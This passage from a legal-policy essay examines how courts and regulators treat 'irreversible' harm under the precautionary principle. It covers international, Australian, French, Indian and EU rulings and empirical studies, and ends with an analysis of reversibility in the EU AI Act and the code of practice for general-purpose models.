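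Whether precaution is itself a customary rule now matters less for environmental harm than it did. Every state has a customary duty to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment. If due diligence includes heeding plausible but unproven risks, a state can't excuse ignoring them by showing that precaution is not a customary rule. The question still matters for other kinds of harm. A state accused of ignoring an uncertain risk of such harm could reply that the ICJ has attached precaution only to the duty to prevent environmental harm, and the claimant would need another legal basis.

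### Who has to prove what

The best-known argument for shifting the burden of proof comes from a dissent. After France announced new underground nuclear tests in the South Pacific in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen a case about French testing that the ICJ had closed in 1974. The court dismissed the request by 12 votes to 3 because the earlier judgment concerned only tests in the atmosphere, according to the United Nations' *Request for an Examination of the Situation*.

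Judge Christopher Weeramantry, one of the three, explained his reasons in a dissenting opinion published with the order (ICJ, 1995). He wrote that when a state complains of possible irreversible damage, the state causing the danger may hold most of the information needed to prove or disprove it. New Zealand had submitted what it could, but France had the data from its own test sites. Weeramantry thought environmental law could not work unless it dealt with this difficulty, and he saw the precautionary principle as the answer. If it was reasonably possible that radioactive waste would enter the sea, those who called the activity safe had to establish that it was safe.

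Part of Weeramantry's argument would apply even if the damage were easy to clean up, because France would still hold the data. Irreversibility adds a reason not to wait, since a court that lets the tests proceed can't undo the contamination once the data become available. Weeramantry noted that one radioactive by-product has a half-life of more than 20,000 years.

Weeramantry's version of the shift in the burden of proof requires less than proof of perfect safety, which Preston and the EU judges considered impossible. New Zealand was willing to accept a ruling that barred France from testing until it had carried out an environmental impact assessment, a study of an activity's likely effects. France could carry one out, and if the assessment confirmed that the tests were safe, New Zealand's claim would fail.

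The full ICJ took the opposite view in *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010). Argentina complained that mills on the Uruguayan bank would pollute the river the two countries share. It argued that their 1975 treaty on the river took a precautionary approach, which reversed the burden of proof or at least placed it equally on both sides. The court accepted in paragraph 164 that precaution might help it interpret the treaty, but held that this did not reverse the burden. Each party still had to prove the facts it asserted, and Argentina failed to prove that the mill then operating had harmed the river in breach of the treaty.

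There are good reasons for this rule. If an allegation were enough to shift the burden, a state could obstruct its neighbour's factories by raising doubts that take far more work to answer than to raise. The state that creates a risk also does not always hold the information. Both sides in *Pulp Mills* submitted a vast amount of scientific material, so Argentina was in a much better position than New Zealand had been.

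The court did not answer Weeramantry's point about cases in which one side holds the evidence, saying only that the defendant should cooperate by providing what it has. That helps if judges are willing to draw conclusions from a refusal. They have done something similar since the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, about mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters. The ICJ held that Albania's exclusive control of those waters did not shift the burden of proof, but it let Britain rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence.

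Impact assessments are another partial solution. In *Pulp Mills*, the ICJ held that general international law requires an assessment when an industrial project may do significant harm across a border. In 2025 the court described this requirement as part of a wider rule that states must assess risks to the environment. The state that controls the activity therefore has to produce evidence, but the complaining state still loses if that evidence is inconclusive. Preston's burden shift in Australian law goes further, because remaining doubt about the damage counts against the developer.

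The ICJ did reverse the burden of proof in one situation in 2025. A state that stays outside the climate treaties, and does not cooperate with their members in an equivalent way, has the "full burden" of showing that it meets its customary duties. The judges based this on the state's failure to cooperate, not on scientific uncertainty, so the passage gives little support to a general shift of the burden on precautionary grounds.

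### Where irreversibility changed the reasoning

The table places each ruling on the scale and records how irreversibility entered the judges' reasoning about precaution or prevention.

| Ruling | Strength accepted | Role of irreversibility |
|---|---|---|
| *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997) | No permission to break a treaty because of uncertain harm | A general reason for vigilance and prevention |
| *Hormones* (1998) | Permission, within the trade agreement | An example of when governments are commonly cautious |
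| *Southern Bluefin Tuna* (1999) | Temporary duty to limit catches | None; the test was "serious harm" |
| *MOX Plant* (2001) | Duty to cooperate and share information | Ireland argued it, but the judges did not decide it |
| *Biotech* (2006) | Permission, if evidence is insufficient | None in the result |
| *Tătar* (2009) | Duty to assess the risk and inform the public | None in the result |
| *Pulp Mills* (2010) | Help with interpretation, but no proof rule | None in the ruling on the burden of proof |
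| Seabed opinion (2011) | Duty, as part of due diligence | Mentioned as a limit on Principle 15 |
| Inter-American opinion (2017) | Duty | One of two alternative triggers |
| ITLOS climate opinion (2024) | Duty, as part of due diligence | A reason to demand more care |
| Inter-American opinion (2025) | Duty, plus a separate prohibition | Part of the definition of what is prohibited |
| ICJ climate opinion (2025) | Duty, as part of due diligence | Appears only where the judges cite other texts |

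In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the ICJ said that vigilance and prevention are required because environmental damage is often irreversible and compensation is a limited remedy. It told Hungary and Slovakia to look afresh at the environmental effects of the power plant that Slovakia was by then operating. The judges were describing environmental damage in general, much as the North Sea states had done at Bremen, and neither country had to prove that a particular harm to the Danube would be permanent.

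The MOX dispute came closest to a ruling on what "irreversible" means. *Usine MOX* (2001), the French text of the ITLOS order, records Ireland's argument that opening the plant was itself close to irreversible in practice, because once plutonium had entered the system, Britain could not restore the earlier situation simply by ceasing to supply more. Britain replied that neither opening the plant nor introducing plutonium was irreversible, although decommissioning might cause the operator technical and financial difficulties. The two governments largely agreed about the difficulties but disagreed about whether they were enough to make these steps irreversible.

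The tribunal did not have to choose, because it asked only whether serious harm or damage to Ireland's rights was likely before the arbitrators could take over the case. That test suits a sudden accident better than a commitment that is hard to reverse, since a plant may do no measurable damage in its first two months but become much harder to close during that time.

In 2024, ITLOS held that states must meet a stringent standard of due diligence because greenhouse gases carry a high risk of "serious and irreversible" harm to the sea. Under this ruling, irreversibility raises the standard, so a permanent harm calls for more effort than a temporary harm of the same size. The phrase "serious and irreversible" describes the harm that scientists expect and is not a condition that every claimant must meet. The ICJ also required a high level of care in 2025, but it tied that level to the probability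 and seriousness of harm. It quoted climate scientists' warning that many changes will be irreversible for centuries or millennia when it discussed fairness to future generations, not when it discussed diligence.

The Inter-American Court went furthest when, in 2025, a divided court declared that international law absolutely prohibits human conduct that could irreversibly damage the balance of the ecosystems on which life depends. It gave this prohibition the rank of *jus cogens*, a class of rules, including the bans on genocide and slavery, that states can't set aside even by agreement. The prohibition doesn't cover harm that is merely serious, so a judge would have to decide what "irreversibly" means. It resembles the prohibition in the 1982 World Charter for Nature, which Principle 15 had dropped. Three weeks later, the ICJ published an opinion holding that states owe their climate duties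 to the whole international community, but it did not give those duties the rank of *jus cogens*.

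## Have courts and regulators applied irreversibility consistently?

Courts can differ in whether they define "irreversible," whether they treat irreversibility separately from seriousness, how much evidence they require that damage would be permanent, and whether a finding of permanence changes their decisions. They could be consistent on some of these points and inconsistent on others.

On three of the four points, courts in Australia, Europe and India have behaved much like the international courts. They rarely define irreversibility, rarely separate it from seriousness and almost never decide a case because of it. They differ much more about evidence, usually the evidence for any threat, whether permanent or not. IISD's claim that courts have mentioned the precautionary principle but have been careful not to base decisions on it is close to true for irreversibility, but too strong for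 the principle as a whole. Judges have used precaution to stop logging in Victoria and to uphold a European ban on antibiotics in animal feed.

### One coal mine under two statutes

*The Precautionary Principle: A Thrill Ride on the Roller Coaster of Energy and Climate Law* (Lyster and Coonan, 2009) describes how opponents challenged the same Australian coal mine under two statutes and got different results. The mining company planned to extract up to 10.5 million tonnes of coal a year for 21 years at Anvil Hill, in the Hunter Valley of New South Wales.

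In *Gray v Minister for Planning* (2006), an objector to a proposed coal mine relied on the state's planning law. The head of the planning department had accepted an environmental assessment that counted the greenhouse gases from mining the coal but not those from burning it. Justice Pain held that the department head had therefore failed to take the precautionary principle into account. She said the principle requires officials to assume a threat of serious or irreversible damage even if scientists are unsure that it exists. She did not forbid the mine, and said the minister could weigh climate change against other considerations.

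Under the federal environment act, the mine needed approval only if it was likely to have a "significant impact" on certain protected things, such as a listed wetland. An official calculated that burning all the coal would produce the equivalent of about 0.04% of current annual emissions, and called this negligible. The Federal Court upheld her decision in 2007. The objectors in that case had not relied on precaution.

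In 2006, the Wildlife Preservation Society of Queensland relied on the precautionary principle in a Federal Court case over two Queensland coal mines. Justice Dowsett doubted that the principle applied to that kind of decision and said that, in any event, nobody had established that either mine would cause serious or irreversible damage. Justice Pain, ruling a few months later, told officials to assume such damage, which Dowsett had wanted the objectors to prove. Neither approach quite matches Justice Preston's test in the Telstra case, which requires some evidence of a threat before anyone has to assume that it is real. The Society might have failed that test too, because it had not tried to estimate how much the mines would add to global warming.

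Climate change is a strong candidate for irreversible damage, but none of these rulings depended on whether anyone could undo the warming. Neither did a 1994 ruling on a power station in New South Wales that Greenpeace opposed. The judge accepted that uncertainty about the effects of the station's emissions triggered the precautionary principle, but she approved the station anyway. Her only condition about greenhouse gases was a tree-planting programme.

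### Phone masts and power lines

In February 2009, three years after Telstra won permission for its antennas at Cheltenham, an appeal court at Versailles ordered the phone company Bouygues Telecom to take down a mast near Lyon. Like Telstra's antennas, the mast complied with the legal limits on emissions. The judges reasoned that nobody could guarantee the neighbours that it was harmless, and that living with the resulting fear was an abnormal nuisance. They awarded €7,000 to each of the three couples who had sued.

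The scientific evidence had not changed enough to explain the difference. The French neighbours were suing over a nuisance, so their fear was itself the harm, whereas the Australian residents' fear was only weak evidence of some other harm. The neighbours' fear was reversible, since it would presumably end once the mast was gone, so it would not have met the standard in Article 5 of France's Charter for the Environment, which requires damage to be both serious and irreversible.

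France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, reached a result closer to Preston's. In 2010 it held that planning officials must respect Article 5, but found no evidence of even an uncertain risk that would justify refusing a phone mast. In 2012 the Tribunal des conflits, which settles jurisdictional disputes between the civil and administrative courts, barred civil judges from ordering the removal of licensed masts on health grounds, though neighbours could still seek damages.

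The Conseil d'État took a suspected danger more seriously in *Association coordination interrégionale Stop THT* (2013). Campaigners challenged the approval of a 400,000-volt power line in north-western France. Several studies had found a statistical association between strong magnetic fields in the home and childhood leukaemia, although none had proved that the fields cause the disease. The judges held that these studies made the risk plausible enough for the precautionary principle to apply. They still upheld the approval. The grid operator had agreed to monitor the effects and offered to buy homes within 100 metres of the line, and the judges did not consider these measures manifestly inadequate.

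In the same judgment, the judges extended Article 5 to environmental harm that might affect people's health. For such harm, they asked only whether the effect on health could be serious. For damage to the environment itself, they kept the words "grave et irréversible". Nine years earlier, in a 2004 report, Kosciusko-Morizet had defended requiring damage to be both serious and irreversible, partly on the ground that Article 5 did not cover health.

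French judges demand more evidence from someone who seeks compensation. In 2011 the Cour de cassation, the highest civil court, ruled against farmers who blamed a high-voltage line for illness in their animals. It held that the precautionary principle does not relieve claimants of proving that the line caused the harm. A plausible risk may therefore be enough to require precautions when officials approve a line, but is not enough to make the operator pay for damage afterwards.

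### Tanneries and a dam

The Supreme Court of India made precaution part of national law in *Vellore Citizens' Welfare Forum v. Union of India* (1996). Hundreds of tanneries in Tamil Nadu were discharging untreated waste onto land and into rivers. One survey found that about 35,000 hectares of farmland had become partly or wholly unfit for crops. The court fined each tannery 10,000 rupees and ordered them to control their pollution or close.

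The court gave the principle three parts: authorities must anticipate and prevent environmental harm; where there are threats of "serious and irreversible damage", a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures; and the developer must show that its activity is environmentally benign. The court added this burden of proof to the Rio Declaration's version and, without explaining why, replaced its "or" with "and". On a strict reading of "and", the tanneries could have argued that polluted soil and groundwater may recover, but the court did not make its orders depend on whether they would.

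Four years later the same court allowed construction of the Sardar Sarovar dam to continue, in *Narmada Bachao Andolan v. Union of India* (2000). The reservoir would flood about 37,000 hectares and displace tens of thousands of families. The majority held that the reversed burden of proof applies to polluting industries when the extent of the damage is unknown. It considered a large dam's effects known, so the authorities only had to reduce them. Australian judges later reasoned similarly about the ring road at Gelorup.

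This reasoning can exclude precaution where damage is most permanent. A reservoir is much harder to undo than many kinds of pollution, and its effects count as "known" partly because the water will certainly cover the valley. The majority's premise was also open to doubt. Justice Bharucha pointed out in his dissent that the government had cleared the project in 1987 before the necessary environmental studies were complete. He would have stopped construction until experts had examined the effects. The majority gave weight to the campaigners' delay in suing until 1994, after years of construction and spending. Stephen Breyer had warned in *Sierra Club v. Marsh* that a project becomes harder to abandon as people invest in it.

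### Ten decisions compared

The table puts the four questions to these rulings and to several from earlier sections.

| Decision | Did the judges define "irreversible"? | Did it count separately from seriousness? | What evidence did they want? | Did it change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vellore* (India, 1996) | No | No | The pollution was already visible | No |
| *Southern Bluefin Tuna* (ITLOS, 1999) | No | No, the test was "serious harm" | Inconclusive science was enough | No |
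| *Narmada* (India, 2000) | No | No | Unknown effects, which the majority did not find | No |
| *MOX Plant* (ITLOS, 2001) | No, though both states argued about it | No | Likely harm before arbitrators could take over | No |
| *Alpharma* (EU, 2002) | No | No, it was one aspect of severity | Scientific data that adequately support the risk | No |
| *Telstra* (Australia, 2006) | In part, by the time, difficulty and cost of reversal | No, it was one of eight factors | Scientific evidence of a threat | No |
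| Queensland coal mines (Australia, 2006) | No | No | Proof that the mines would do the damage | No |
| *Gray* (Australia, 2006) | No | No | None, since officials had to assume the threat | No |
| *Stop THT* (France, 2013) | No | Yes for the environment, but not for health | Specific evidence that the risk is plausible | No |
| *Sweetman* (EU, 2013) | In part, as "lasting and irreparable" loss | Yes | The loss of habitat was not in doubt | Yes |

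These ten decisions are not a random sample, and they probably exaggerate the influence of irreversibility, because a statute, a party or a judge had raised it in most of them. Even so, irreversibility changed the result only in *Sweetman*, the case about a road across limestone pavement in Ireland. That case involved little of the scientific uncertainty for which Principle 15 was written, since nobody seriously doubted that the road would destroy part of the pavement.

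Courts and regulators have differed on how much evidence of a threat they require. The two extremes, assuming the threat and requiring proof of it, come from the same country in the same year.

### What larger samples show

A handful of rulings can't show how common a pattern is. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) is more systematic. Garnett and Parsons searched the EU's legal database and found 113 directives, regulations and decisions, and 109 judgments, that contain the words "precautionary principle". They studied 15 of these closely: eight pieces of legislation, three decisions by the Council or the Commission, and four judgments in disputes between member states and the Commission.

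One study rated eight pieces of legislation and seven decisions and judgments by the severity of the possible harm, the standard of evidence and the kind of action taken. A "weak" application requires firm evidence and usually involves managing a risk rather than banning the product. A "strong" application requires less evidence, often results in a ban, and usually makes the producer prove safety. Three pieces of legislation were strong, three moderate and two weak. The decisions and judgments varied less: five were weak, one was weak to moderate, and the judgment upholding the ban on British beef was moderate to strong.

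Garnett and Parsons concluded that lawmakers had not followed the Commission's guidance consistently, and that the courts had come closer by asking for plausible evidence of a hazard. They also noticed that authorities demanded less evidence when the threat to human health was severe, but this observation rests heavily on the beef case. Their ratings of the standard of proof are also uncertain. In their table, they rate the standard for a Dutch restriction on creosote, a wood preservative, as "high", but in the text they call it "relatively low".

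The study counted irreversibility as part of severity, so it can't show whether irreversibility matters by itself. It also misquoted the Rio Declaration as referring to "serious and irreversible damage", as the Indian judges had. Still, its ratings give little sign that lawmakers are stricter about permanent harm. It rated the regulation on alien fish and other aquatic species as only moderate, although an invasive species is often impossible to remove once it has spread through a river system. It rated the directive on offshore oil and gas as weak. Under that directive, operators must reduce the risk of a major accident only until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

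The pesticide company Syngenta paid for Cranfield University's *An empirical study of the use of the precautionary principle in EU legislation*. According to the paper, Syngenta approached the university because of an earlier paper on pesticides in drinking water, and insisted that the researchers have complete academic freedom. The finding that lawmakers act on uneven evidence suits a company whose products they restrict. But readers can check the ratings against the published laws, and the choice of only 15 cases is a bigger weakness than the funding.

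*Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) compared whole legal systems to test the common belief that Europe is cautious about new risks and America is bold. The researchers collected nearly 12,000 entries from published lists of risks, merged them into 2,878 distinct risks and drew 100 at random. Two researchers independently judged which side had the stricter rules on each risk in every year from 1970 to 2004. They scored each year +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if the two were equal or they could not tell, then weighted each score by their confidence in it.

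The average was 0.04, too close to zero to show any real difference. Europe and the United States were equally strict throughout on 33 of the 100 risks, but the researchers recorded 12 of these as ties because they found no information on regulation. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 risks and the United States on 14. The overall shift towards stricter regulation in Europe relative to the United States after about 1990 was small, equivalent to between three and six of the 100 risks changing from being more strictly regulated in the United States to being more strictly regulated in Europe.

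The scores compare rules on paper, not how well officials enforced them, and they count a trivial risk the same as a grave one. Strictness was also hard to judge. The two researchers' weighted scores differed by 0.10 on average, more than the 0.06 by which Europe's score rose between the first and last five years, though both researchers found the same trend.

*The Reality of Precaution* (2011), a book by many of the same researchers, combined these scores with about a dozen case studies. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues summarise the results in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013) and defend them against the political scientist David Vogel, who had argued that Europe became stricter than the United States around 1990. They attribute the disagreement mainly to Vogel's choice of prominent cases. In their random sample, only five risks in 100 followed the pattern he described. In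 their case studies, they found that Europe had become more precautionary about genetically modified food, toxic chemicals and climate change, and the United States about mad cow disease, fine particles in the air, smoking and terrorism.

The examples suggest that irreversibility does not predict whether Europe or the United States will be stricter, although neither the scores nor the case studies measured it. Climate change and mad cow disease both threaten permanent harm, but Europe became stricter about climate change and the United States became stricter about mad cow disease.

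Inconsistency would matter more if it led governments to regulate many risks that turned out not to exist. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on a suspected risk and scientists had later concluded with high confidence that the risk did not exist.

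Four cases qualified, all from the United States:

- In 1971 the agriculture department encouraged farmers to plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return and destroy much of the harvest.
- In 1976 the government began vaccinating the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977 it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people.
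- The food regulator was slow to allow irradiation, which kills germs in food.

The paper classifies four of the 88 cases as false alarms, 28 as real risks and 32 as scientifically unsettled. Governments had never regulated another 11, and the remaining 13 involved either a risk that critics had defined too narrowly or a trade-off between two risks. It would therefore be a mistake to read four out of 88 as an error rate of under 5%. If only the real risks and the confirmed false alarms count, four out of 32 were false, or one in eight. Even that figure depends on which cases critics chose to complain about.

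In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticised an earlier version of the study for using questionable criteria that label many highly uncertain risks as "real". The list does count the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate as a real risk, which many scientists would dispute. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but are confident that false alarms are rare. The study better supports the narrower conclusion that critics had often called a risk imaginary before the science justified it.

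The paper also suggests that officials can quickly correct a mistaken restriction, while a neglected danger may do lasting harm. Neither the saccharin labels nor the swine flu programme fits this description. The labelling requirement lasted 23 years, until Congress repealed it in 2000. The swine flu programme reached about 40 million people before it ended, and some of them died as a result.

### Why the decisions differ

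Differences in statutory wording explain some of the results. At Anvil Hill, the state law led the judge to consider the principles of sustainable development, while the federal test was limited to significant impacts on a short list of protected things. But wording can't explain why the Indian judges treated the tanneries and the dam differently, since they applied the same doctrine to both. And although Australian statutes say "serious or irreversible", Preston used a single list of factors for both words.

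The judges' roles also differed. Preston could decide for himself whether Telstra should have its antennas, while the judges in the Gelorup case, the EU courts and ITLOS, in its interim orders on tuna and the MOX plant, had narrower tasks. A judge with a narrower task has less reason to decide whether damage is irreversible, which helps explain why so many judgments say little about the word. It does not explain why Preston, who had no such limit, gave the word no separate effect.

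The Conseil d'État applied the same constitutional article in its rulings on masts and power lines, and the best explanation for the difference between them is that the campaigners against the power line had better scientific evidence. Different evidence can't explain the conflict between Pain and Dowsett, who in 2006 both considered the climatic effects of burning coal.

The vagueness of "irreversible" better explains why judges seldom rely on the word than why their decisions differ. Some writers blame it for those differences, but a vague word can change a judgment only if the judge relies on it. Politicians and litigants have stretched the word's meaning. Saddier's table for the French parliament listed bee deaths, but not global warming, as irreversible, and Ireland and Britain disagreed about whether opening a nuclear fuel plant could be undone.

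It can also reasonably be argued that this variation is justified, because a principle that depends on context should produce different results in different contexts. On this view, treating cases as different as a phone mast and a coal mine alike would be a worse inconsistency. The OECD reports that the European Commission has praised a "gradated" approach to wind farms in the Black Forest, where planners must protect the capercaillie, a large grouse. Preston took a similar approach in 2007, when he approved a wind farm at Taralga, in New South Wales, to help limit climate change but added precautionary conditions in case builders found threatened plants on the site.

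This defence works only if the decisions differ because the risks differ in relevant ways. The ban on British beef fits, because the EU acted on incomplete evidence when the possible harm was a fatal disease. So does the contrast between the French masts and the power line. The Australian coal rulings do not fit well, because the judges disagreed about who had to show what even though the type of damage was the same. If courts were responding properly to context, they would also accept weaker evidence or require stronger measures for permanent harm than for temporary harm of the same size. ITLOS endorsed something like this in its 2024 climate opinion, but the ten decisions in the table show little sign of it.

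Researchers could test these explanations. They could draw several hundred rulings at random and have two people rate the permanence of the harm separately from its size, without knowing who won. If courts accepted weaker evidence for permanent harms than for temporary harms of similar size, that would support the defence from context. Comparing more pairs of cases like the two on Anvil Hill, which concerned one project under two laws, would show how much the wording matters. The New South Wales court both decides planning appeals afresh and reviews whether officials acted lawfully, so researchers could compare its decisions in the two roles under the same planning statute. To isolate the effect of the scientific evidence, they could compare one court's rulings on one product before and after a major new study.

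Testing whether the word "irreversible" is too vague to guide a court would require an experiment. Researchers could give 50 judges the same file on the MOX plant and ask each whether opening the plant was irreversible. If the judges split evenly, the word would be too vague. If nearly all agreed, the differences between real decisions would have to come from the statutes, the judges' powers or the evidence.

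## Irreversibility in the EU's rules on AI

EU judges have not made irreversible harm a condition for precaution, but legislation can do so. The AI Act of June 2024 bans a few uses of AI, regulates a longer list of "high-risk" uses and sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Only a few of its provisions mention whether harm can be reversed, and reversibility has a different effect in each.

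### Adding a use to the high-risk list

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment, policing and critical infrastructure. Companies that sell systems for these uses must manage the risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. Under Article 7, the European Commission may add a use in one of these areas if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already listed. The Commission must consider eleven criteria, including how autonomously the system acts, how vulnerable the people affected are and what benefits the system brings. Article 7(2)(i) adds how far the system's outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means of correcting it.

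The word "easily" makes this broader than the Rio Declaration's "irreversible", because even a harm that people could undo with moderate effort counts against the system.

The rest of Article 7(2)(i) settles most cases by providing that outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible". Lawyers call this a deeming rule, because officials must treat something as true whatever the facts. For example, software that decides which pupils get extra time in exams might wrongly refuse it to a dyslexic pupil, whose school lets her resit the paper a week later. If the refusal discriminated against her because of a disability, it affected a fundamental right, and the Commission must treat it as not easily reversible when assessing the software, even though most people would call the mistake easy to correct.

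The deeming rule means the criterion is met almost automatically, because the Commission can add a use only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission also can't use the criterion to judge whether a new use is better or worse than those already on the list, because those uses threaten the same interests and so fall under the deeming rule too.

The Commission still has a little discretion. It could treat a wrongful deportation as harder to reverse than a wrongly marked essay, since the rule establishes only that neither is easy to reverse. A company could also argue that an error had no adverse impact if a clerk caught it before it reached anyone.

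The Commission's original 2021 proposal applied the deeming rule only to health and safety. Lawmakers then added fundamental rights, which greatly widened the rule because many listed uses, such as sorting job applications, threaten people's rights rather than their bodies. Under the wider rule, a company cannot keep its product off the list by promising to fix mistakes afterwards. The rule also leaves the Commission with no separate criterion for how long harm lasts, so officials would probably have to consider duration under the criterion of the harm's "intensity".

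The same criteria apply when the Commission removes a use from the list, so a company can't get a use removed just by showing that its system's errors are easy to correct. But under Article 6(3), a provider whose product falls under Annex III can take it out of the high-risk category itself by concluding that it poses no significant risk in practice. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that the Act sets some conditions for this but no general criteria, and that the Commission has presented no specific method for calculating risk. The paper warns of "risk hacking", in which companies exploit this freedom to place their systems in too low a category. None of the conditions concerns reversibility, so a company need not consider it when it opts out.

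The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, but left the wording of Article 7 unchanged. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, reproduces the amendments in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its annotated copy of the provision, *Article 7*, gives 2 December 2027 as the date the article starts to apply to the uses in Annex III.

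### Testing on the public

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act lets companies test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before selling them, but only if people can effectively reverse and disregard the systems' predictions, recommendations and decisions. For example, a company could test software that sorts job applications if recruiters can reinstate an applicant whom the software wrongly rejected. It would struggle to meet the condition if the employer had already filled the job. The condition applies even if the possible harm is minor and scientists fully understand it.

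The Digital Omnibus added a separate Article 60a for AI in products such as cars, trains and aircraft. EU countries that allow real-world tests of these products must apply a list of conditions taken from Article 60. The list leaves out the condition on reversal, although an AI error in these products can easily kill someone. Lawmakers may have reasoned that nobody can reverse a car's braking after it happens. Countries must still ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

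### Serious incidents

Providers of high-risk systems must report any "serious incident" to the authorities. Under Article 3(49), serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Point (b) also covers "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". Providers must report such a disruption within two days of becoming aware of it.

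As in France's Charter for the Environment, the "and" excludes harm that is serious but reversible. If the software that balances a regional electricity grid failed and two million people lost power for three days before engineers restored it, point (b) would not cover the blackout. The provider would still have to report it under another point if, for example, a patient on a home ventilator died.

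Point (b) makes more sense on the practical reading of "irreversible" than on the strict one. On the practical reading, if a failure destroyed transformers that take two years to replace, the disruption would be irreversible for the people who depend on them. On the strict reading, point (b) would cover hardly anything, because engineers can nearly always rebuild a substation.

The short deadline makes the condition harder to apply, because two days into a blackout engineers may not know whether the transformers will work again. A cautious provider will report anyway, and the Act allows an incomplete first report, but a reluctant provider can justify not reporting by saying that the damage did not yet look permanent. Permanence is a strange condition for a duty to report, though it might make sense for a ban, which can be very costly.

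The Digital Omnibus did not amend this definition, which has applied since February 2025, or Article 73, which sets the reporting deadlines. But the main rules on high-risk systems will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The reporting duty will therefore probably have little effect before those dates.

The Omnibus changed who receives some of the reports. A company that develops both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it will normally report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees AI, instead of a national authority. The amendment makes an exception for AI used in critical infrastructure, so most reports under point (b) will probably still go to national authorities.

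### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have extra duties because their models may create systemic risk. These duties have applied since August 2025, according to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026). A developer can meet them by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in the code's part on systemic risk, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

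In recital (g), companies that sign the code recognise "the important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. The recital's one practical consequence is that companies should consider current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. For example, if a model's user base doubles every few months, its developer should assess the risks for future users as well as today's. The recital does not mention serious or irreversible damage, so it is closer to EU case law than to the Rio Declaration.

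Irreversibility appears in Appendix 1.2, which describes the nature of systemic risks. Three characteristics are essential. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that use the model. Six other characteristics are only "contributing":

- The risk grows with the model's capabilities.
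- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise faster than people can respond.
- It can set off other risks.
- It is "difficult or impossible to reverse".
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

A risk has this characteristic if it causes lasting changes that people could undo only with "extraordinary effort, resources, or time", or could never undo. The spread of stolen model weights would qualify. This definition combines the practical and strict readings of irreversibility and is clearer than anything in the Act on the subject, but the drafters did not say how much effort counts as extraordinary.

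The Code of Practice could hardly have made irreversibility an essential characteristic of systemic risk. The three essential characteristics come from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which does not mention irreversibility, and a voluntary code can't add a condition to a statute. Requiring irreversibility would also have excluded some very large harms, such as a cyberattack that shuts hundreds of hospitals for a week but does no permanent damage.

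Measure 2.1 of the code explains how a company identifies systemic risks. It must always include four:

- Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.
- Loss of human control over a model.
- Large-scale cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation of people.

A company must also look for systemic risks beyond the four compulsory ones. It lists possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, analyses their characteristics, including those in Appendix 1.2, and decides which risks are systemic. Irreversibility matters only in this search, because the drafters already took the characteristics into account when they chose the four compulsory risks. A company can't leave out any of those four by showing that people could undo the damage.

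Suppose a developer lists two risks that would do about the same amount of damage. Criminals might use the model to empty bank accounts, but banks could trace and return most of the money. Other users might fill historical archives with forgeries that nobody could tell from the genuine documents. Irreversibility gives the developer one more reason to classify the forgeries as a systemic risk. But the code does not say how much weight a contributing characteristic has or how many of them are enough, so this may make no difference.

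None of the steps after a company identifies a risk expressly depends on reversibility. The company estimates the probability and severity of the harm, then decides whether the risk is acceptable, usually by comparing the model's capabilities with tiers it set in advance. It also adds a safety margin for uncertainty about the model, the tests and the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead. The company may count permanence as part of severity, as Justice Preston did in the Telstra case, but these steps do not expressly require it to. If it leaves permanence out, the forgeries and the bank fraud could get the same score and the same safeguards.

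Some of the code's measures still make most sense if irreversibility matters. The suggested safeguards include expanding access in stages and not publishing the weights at first, which preserves option value. The security duties end once a developer has securely deleted the weights or published them, since publication leaves no exclusive control to protect. The duties also do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

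The code's commitments use the word "irreversible" only for reports after an incident. The table compares the code's deadlines with those in the Act.

| What the AI led to | High-risk systems under the Act | General-purpose models under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
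| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, or 2 if the breach is widespread | 15 days |

Urgency explains the deadlines better than the permanence of the harm does. A company has ten days to report a death, which nobody can undo, but only two to report an infrastructure disruption that engineers might repair within a few years. A failed power grid endangers more people every hour, so it makes sense to require a faster report. But a quick report helps most while people can still reverse the disruption, and the word "irreversible" excludes those cases.

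### Online platforms

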